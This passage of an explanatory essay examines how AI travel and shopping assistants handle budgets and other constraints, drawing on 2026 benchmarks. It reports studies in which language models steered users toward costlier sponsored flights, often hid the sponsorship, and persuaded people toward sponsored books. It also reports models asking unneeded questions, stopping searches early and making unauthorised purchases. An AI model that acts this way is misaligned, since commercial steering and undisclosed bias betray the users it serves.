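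So far, the assistant has only tried to do what is best for the traveller. A provider that earns a commission on D has another reason to consider the traveller flexible. If it receives $20 for each ticket and bears none of the costs *c* and *h*, it profits from showing D whenever there is any chance of a sale, regardless of the 8.9% threshold.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google introduced ads in its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026.

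Wu and colleagues had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants for a company with sponsors. The instructions encouraged the models to favour the sponsoring airlines but didn't require it. Given a choice between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average. Recommending a flight that a traveller with exactly $500 on their card can't pay for would be a serious case of under-filtering.

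In another experiment, the user asked to book with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model suggested a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. When models suggested an alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, although Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights. An assistant can therefore seem helpful and say nothing untrue while reopening a user's choice of airline for commercial reasons.

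Newer models may behave differently, but the tendency wasn't limited to the ones in that study. Maier and colleagues found that ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1%. A table like this would be a good way to present B, because the traveller could see both the extra $50 and the missing stop. But if it included D, it would put the tempting fare right next to A's.

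In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book.

| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
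| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade them without their noticing | 40.7% |

Moving sponsored books to the front of the chatbot's list made no significant difference, but persuasion had a large effect, which labels didn't significantly reduce. Fewer than one in four people in the persuasion groups without labels noticed any bias. If labels work no better for near misses, marking B "over your limit" won't protect the traveller from an enthusiastic description of it, so the assistant should describe B as neutrally as it describes A.

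Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it, so persuasion doesn't always lead to regret. But the sponsored books were a random selection and no worse than the others on average. People would probably have more regrets about a flight at twice the price.

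A provider can also influence which exceptions come up. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) considers a platform that asks about the feature on which a sponsored product does best. A user might truthfully answer yes to "Would you pay more to avoid changing planes?" but care even more about not leaving at 5 a.m. The assistant might then recommend a nonstop flight at dawn. Even a recommender with no information about the sponsorship can make this mistake, because it has only the user's answers. The paper relies on a synthetic test, so it doesn't show how much real shoppers lose this way.

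Other websites can mislead the assistant itself. *CAVEAT* (2026) reports that AI shopping agents often stop after comparing a few products that meet the hard requirements. A seller who pays for a place near the top of the results can therefore win the sale before the agent reaches a better product. Auditing the excluded options wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the agent never found the better product.

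A provider can also profit from strictness, for example by treating the $500 cap as absolute when A pays a commission and B doesn't. The part of the assistant that estimates *q*, *G* and *h* should therefore have no access to commission data, and the assistant should tell the traveller when its provider earns money from a suggestion. Outsiders can check for bias by changing which airline pays, much as Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random in each trial. If the assistant treats the traveller as flexible about Airline X only when Airline X is a sponsor, the commission is affecting its judgment.

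## How well do current AI agents decide whether to act, ask or relax a constraint?

An assistant that has finished searching can act on what it found, ask the traveller a question, or suggest relaxing one of their constraints. Researchers have tested AI agents on all three, mostly with requests that have one correct response. The clearest reason to relax a constraint is that the request can't be met as stated, since more searching won't help.

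### Repairing an infeasible request

Suppose the wedding traveller insists on a nonstop flight, and B has sold out. A has a stop, C arrives a day late and D is with Airline X, so no flight qualifies. To find out why, a program can look for a minimal conflict, which is a set of constraints that no option fully satisfies, although dropping any one of them would let some option satisfy the rest.

The program removes the constraints one at a time. No flight is suitable even without the $500 cap, so the program leaves the cap out. Flight A qualifies if the nonstop requirement is removed, C if the Friday deadline is removed, and D if the airline rule is removed. The minimal conflict is therefore those three constraints, and offering to raise the budget would waste the traveller's time.

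The conflict doesn't show which constraint should give way. For that, the program needs a list of changes the traveller permits and a cost for each. If the traveller permits only a change of planes, the repair is to accept one stop and take A. Now suppose a seat on B opens up. If the traveller puts the cost of a stop at $120 and also permits going up to $50 over budget, counted dollar for dollar, the cheapest repair is to raise the cap by $30 and take B. (A request can contain several separate conflicts. If no hotel meets the traveller's conditions either, the repair has to change something about the hotel too.)

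An assistant can let the user choose how to change a request instead of guessing how much each constraint matters to them. *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (Meflah, Brabra and Gaaloul, 2026) describes such a system for ordering cloud computing services. A customer might want a component that scales automatically but keeps one fixed network address. When the system finds a conflict, it proposes small changes that would make the request possible, the customer chooses one, and the system checks for new conflicts. On 70 requests, it detected conflicts more accurately than language models given only a prompt. A similar system for flights would offer the traveller a stop, a Saturday arrival or Airline X, which would not suit someone trying to resist Airline X.

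### When uncertainty doesn't matter

An assistant can be unsure what the user wants and still know what to do. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* makes this precise. Let Γ(*p*) be the set of options that would be acceptable if the user's full preferences were *p*. The assistant should look at

*R* = the intersection of Γ(*p*) over every *p* consistent with what the user has told it

If *R* contains an option, that option is acceptable whatever the user's remaining preferences turn out to be, so the assistant should act. If each possible set of preferences has an acceptable option but no option is acceptable under all of them, the assistant should ask the question that would determine which option to choose. If no option meets the hard constraints, it should propose the permitted change that the user would mind least, along with an option that the change makes possible.

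The weighted costs for the wedding flights show the difference. B had a total cost of $560, A of $600 and D of $350 plus *w*, the penalty for Airline X. If the assistant knows only that *w* is either $300 or $1,000, B is cheapest in both cases and there is nothing to ask. If *w* could be $100 or $300, D might be the cheapest at $450, so the assistant should ask. (This assumes that the traveller is willing to weigh the airline against the fare at all.)

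*Ask, Relax, or Act?* includes an example in which four residents rank four apartments. The table shows its six tasks, which form three pairs.

| What is uncertain or required | Correct response |
|---|---|
| One resident's order of apartments 1 and 3 is missing, and the group wants to avoid a choice that anyone ranks very low. | Act: apartment 1 is best either way. |
| The same, but the order of apartments 1 and 2 is missing. | Ask that resident. |
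| The group may want the lowest total of ranks or the most first choices. | Act: apartment 4 is best either way. |
| The same, but the group may instead want to avoid a very low rank. | Ask which aim it has. |
| Rent must be at most 10,000 and the commute at most 18 minutes. | Act: apartment 3 qualifies. |
| Rent must be at most 7,000 and the commute at most 18 minutes. | Relax a limit. |

The two tasks in each pair involve the same kind of uncertainty or constraint, but only one calls for a question or a change. A model that asks whenever information is missing will therefore get half of the first four tasks wrong.

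The last task has two accepted repairs. The group can raise the rent limit to 10,000 and take apartment 3, or raise the commute limit to 52 minutes and take apartment 4. Apartment 1, at 9,500 with a 36-minute commute, isn't an accepted repair because it breaks both limits. But real residents might well prefer it, because it exceeds the rent limit by less than apartment 3 does and the commute limit by less than apartment 4 does, and it best fits the group's aim when there are no limits.

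### Asking when there is no need to ask

The main test had 4,320 prompts about apartments, meeting times, object allocation and stable matching. Stable matching means pairing up two groups so that no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Half of the prompts called for action. Exact solvers computed the correct decisions, and the models had to answer without tools.

| Model | Correct decision | Both decisions in a pair correct | Correct decision with accepted content |
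|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 92.57% | 85.56% | 50.79% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 91.50% | 83.01% | 51.23% |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 87.25% | 76.39% | 31.11% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.54% | 70.37% | 32.52% |

GPT-6-Astra made 321 errors, 303 of them on tasks where it should have acted. Its error rate was 14% on those tasks and less than 1% on tasks that needed a question or a repair. Most of Claude-5-Sonnet's errors, 468 out of 551, were also on tasks where it should have acted.

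The constraint tasks most resemble screening. GPT-6-Astra recognised all 720 infeasible requests, but it failed to act on 131 of the 720 feasible ones. An assistant making this mistake might suggest that a traveller give something up even though an available flight met every condition.

If GPT-6-Astra's errors on the two halves of each pair were unrelated, it would get both right 85.28% of the time. Its actual score was almost exactly that, so the lower scores for pairs aren't evidence of a further weakness.

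Some of the errors probably occur because the calculations are difficult. To see that a question is unnecessary, a model has to work out the best option under each possibility. Gemini-3.1-Pro decided correctly on 98% of the apartment tasks but only 81% of the matching tasks, and Claude-5-Sonnet scored 94% and 79%. Choosing among four flights is more like the apartment tasks than the matching tasks.

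### How the required answer changed the decision

The researchers gave models 2,160 of the tasks again with a full description of the required answer, including the allowed decisions and what each had to contain. In a third version, the models also had to supply evidence, such as the best action under each possibility. The facts of the tasks stayed the same. The table shows how often the models decided correctly.

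| Model | Original prompt | Answer described | Answer described, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 92.59% | 94.58% | 97.59% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.08% | 95.79% | 96.99% |
| Claude-5-Sonnet | 85.74% | 90.56% | 94.21% |

Another set of tasks used pairs whose two halves shared more surface features. On these tasks, describing the answer raised GPT-6-Astra's score for whole pairs from 76.67% to 98.33%.

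Evidence probably has its effect because a model that has to write down the best action under each possibility will detect when those actions are the same. Reminding models that they could intervene made little difference once the prompt described the answer. The designer of a travel assistant could apply this by making it fill in "best flight if the cap is firm" and "best flight if the cap is flexible" before it asks the traveller whether the cap is firm.

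GPT-6-Astra correctly chose "relax" for all 720 infeasible requests, but none of those responses passed the content check. The check required both the change and the resulting choice, with the choice in a particular field, and every response omitted that field or left it empty. Some responses gave the choice elsewhere, and the original prompts hadn't consistently specified where to put it.

The zero is therefore weak evidence that the model can't repair a request. When the prompt described the answer fully, the share of GPT-6-Astra's responses that were fully correct rose from 51% to 94%. In a follow-up with 540 tasks that needed a question or a repair, the model received a reply to its first response and then completed 99% of the tasks correctly. Still, ordinary booking software would also reject a response with an empty field, so a correct decision is of little use to a traveller if the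 assistant can't pass it on.

### Stopping at the first acceptable option

The apartment tasks list every option in the prompt, but a travel assistant has to find its options first. *COMPASS* tests this with 281 trips to US national parks, in which an agent talks to a simulated user and searches a large database of hotels, flights and permits. The user gives hard constraints and something to optimise, such as price or the number of wish-list features.

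Models met the hard constraints in 70–90% of tasks, but found one of the best qualifying plans in only 20–60%. The leading models rarely misused the search tools. They mostly stopped searching too early, and models that gathered more information did better. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was allowed to write code to search systematically, the share of its plans that ranked in the top 10% of qualifying plans rose from 57% to 66%.

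If an agent stops searching when it finds A, the traveller never hears about B, even though the agent never decided that the $500 cap was firm.

An agent can find eligible options and still choose the wrong one. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026) describes a shopping task in which the item had to cost at most $140 and have at least a year's warranty, with quality as the next priority. No item met the optional delivery and pickup conditions, so Claude Sonnet 5 relaxed them in the required order. This left two eligible items, one at $91 with a quality score of 82 and one at $108 with a score of 96. It bought the cheaper one despite the priority on quality. A record of the purchase would still show that it had met every hard constraint.

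Agents may also treat a target as a limit. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), which covers 22 agent configurations, total spending fell within the accepted range for 85% of requests with a cap, but only 49% of requests to spend "around" some amount. In 36% of the "around" cases, the agents spent too little. Some shoppers would be happy to spend less, but someone who wants a wedding gift worth around $100 may not want a $60 one.

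### Constraints that emerge during the conversation

Users often mention a constraint only when a suggestion breaks it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contains 307 household tasks built around this pattern. For example, an agent might plan to remove wrinkles from a suit with an iron, learn that there is no iron, and then learn that the user is worried about tools that produce a lot of heat. At the middle level of difficulty, a task has about 20 hidden constraints from the surroundings and 22 from the user.

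GPT-5 did best of the ten models, solving 67.75% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 35%, although its final plan satisfied every constraint in 91% of tasks, because a plan also had to be safe, physically plausible and likely to work. Even so, the models broke an already disclosed user constraint once every two tasks on average, and about 18% of tasks ended early because a model kept repeating old mistakes without uncovering anything new.

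Liu and colleagues treat every stated concern as binding, so an agent never has to decide whether the worry about heat is firm.

Agents have more trouble following a user's priorities in longer conversations. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 490 conversations with simulated users. Pass rates were between 87% and 96% when a model mainly had to track changing requirements, but averaged 57% when a soft preference conflicted with a hard rule. Many failures became passes when the researchers put the same information into a single message, so the models could often solve the problem when it wasn't spread over a conversation. An assistant that would respect "I've given them up" in a short request may therefore fail to apply it after ten messages about luggage and hotels.

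*AcCoRD* tests negotiation more directly. One simulated traveller wants a hotel under $300 a night and would accept $400, but doesn't reveal this fallback until the agent reports that it can't find one under $300. On the travel tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.88 out of 1 for preferences it only had to ask about and 0.61 for those that required a fallback. It was the best of the five models tested, but it satisfied every preference in only about a fifth of the travel tasks. That is a demanding standard, because each task had about 11 preferences.

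Prompting the models to state at each step whether they had unresolved uncertainty didn't consistently help. Asking for evidence did improve results in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, but that is a different instruction. A model can say it is uncertain without working out whether the uncertainty affects the choice. The models prompted to state their uncertainty also had no list of possibilities to work through, because the simulated users had revealed only part of what they wanted.

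### Users who don't know what they want yet

Saracay and colleagues, whose sweater study found that shoppers often needed examples or explanations, also built the CoShop benchmark. An agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, and the pair succeeds if it is the target, an item that a real person bought or rated highly. The shopper starts with only a few preferences and forms others when the agent asks a suitable question, shows an example or explains a technical feature.

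Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start. When it had to help the shopper form them, it and the shopper succeeded only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when a question could reveal any preference, but 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. None of the five models explained technical features without being asked.

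In about 20% of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. For example, it asked someone looking for a film whether "mystery/thriller" was a hard requirement or just a strong preference, then asked similar questions about the survival plot and the female lead. Saracay and colleagues consider such questions a poor use of the conversation. That is true in CoShop, because the target always matches what the shopper has said, so no stated preference needs to be relaxed.

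Real requests don't come with that guarantee, so a few well-chosen questions about how strict each requirement is might help a real user, but CoShop can't test this.

### The case that the tests leave out

Many of these tests involve requests with no solution. In *TREK* (2026), 267 of 800 travel tasks are provably infeasible, and an agent earns credit for correctly refusing them. In AWARE-US, the car-buying test, no car ever meets all the buyer's constraints, so the model starts from the premise that at least one must be relaxed. *Trip+* also includes infeasible requests, and finds that models still make mistakes in deciding whether to plan, ask or report that a trip is impossible.

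Other tests specify which constraints are firm. The travellers in *Flex-TravelPlanner* (2025) want certain restaurants "if possible", so the budget clearly comes first. *COMPASS* separates hard constraints from the goal to optimise, and *Ask, Relax, or Act?* lists the permitted changes and states how to compare them. A good score shows that a model can apply such information, but not that it can infer it from wording such as "at most $500" or "I've given them up".

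The wedding request is harder because A is acceptable. The assistant doesn't have to relax a constraint, but B may be much better and is only $30 over the limit. None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can tell when to mention an option like B, and no other published benchmark seems to either.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) come close to testing this in *Preference Is Not Permission*. They gave 16 models a payment method, one product and a spending ceiling for automatic purchases, and told them that the user didn't want unnecessary interruptions. Under the more permissive instructions, models bought an otherwise suitable product 91–99% of the time when it cost less than the ceiling. When it cost 20% more than the ceiling, they bought it 0.4% of the time.

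The models clearly keep to an explicit limit on what they may buy. But a ceiling on automatic purchases isn't a limit on what the user would like to see, and there was only one product, so the models had no acceptable alternative to compare it with. At $600, the product was also 20% over the $500 limit, a larger excess than B's.

The models' other decisions were less careful. When the user's profile described a product as a poor match, they still bought it 89% of the time. In 60% of purchases where the product information didn't settle the user's main concern, the model had noted that the evidence was missing or conflicting. The models asked for confirmation in about 4% of cases. Human annotators, judging as if they were the user, chose "confirm first" in about half.

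This is the opposite of the main error in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, where models intervened too often. The instructions probably account for much of the difference, since the shopping models became too reluctant to buy when given more cautious ones. Whether a model asks too much or too little therefore depends partly on its instructions, and a result from one test may not carry over to an assistant with a different prompt.

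No single setting would have suited all 15 annotators anyway. Shimizu and colleagues found that a simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's own judgments could predict that person's other decisions about automatic purchases with a median accuracy of 79%. When they turned each person's judgments into a short written policy, all 16 models made fewer purchases that the person wouldn't have authorised. GPT-5-mini's rate of such purchases fell from 74% to 20%. (The policies came from the same cases that the researchers used to test the models, so this shows that models can follow a personal policy better than it shows that the policies would work on new purchases.)

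A test of the missing case could use matched pairs, as *Ask, Relax, or Act?* does. In each pair, two travellers would type the same request and have the same four flights available, but they would have given different clues earlier in the conversation. In one pair, the first traveller has exactly $500 on their card and the second chose $500 as a round number, so the assistant should mention B only to the second. In another, one traveller gave up Airline X to resist cheap fares, and the other joined a boycott of the airline that has since ended. An assistant that always hides excluded flights, or always shows them, would be wrong for one traveller in every pair.

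Such a test would be harder to score than to write. A simulated traveller can accept or reject D immediately, but the right answer depends on whether a real traveller would still endorse the choice after the trip.
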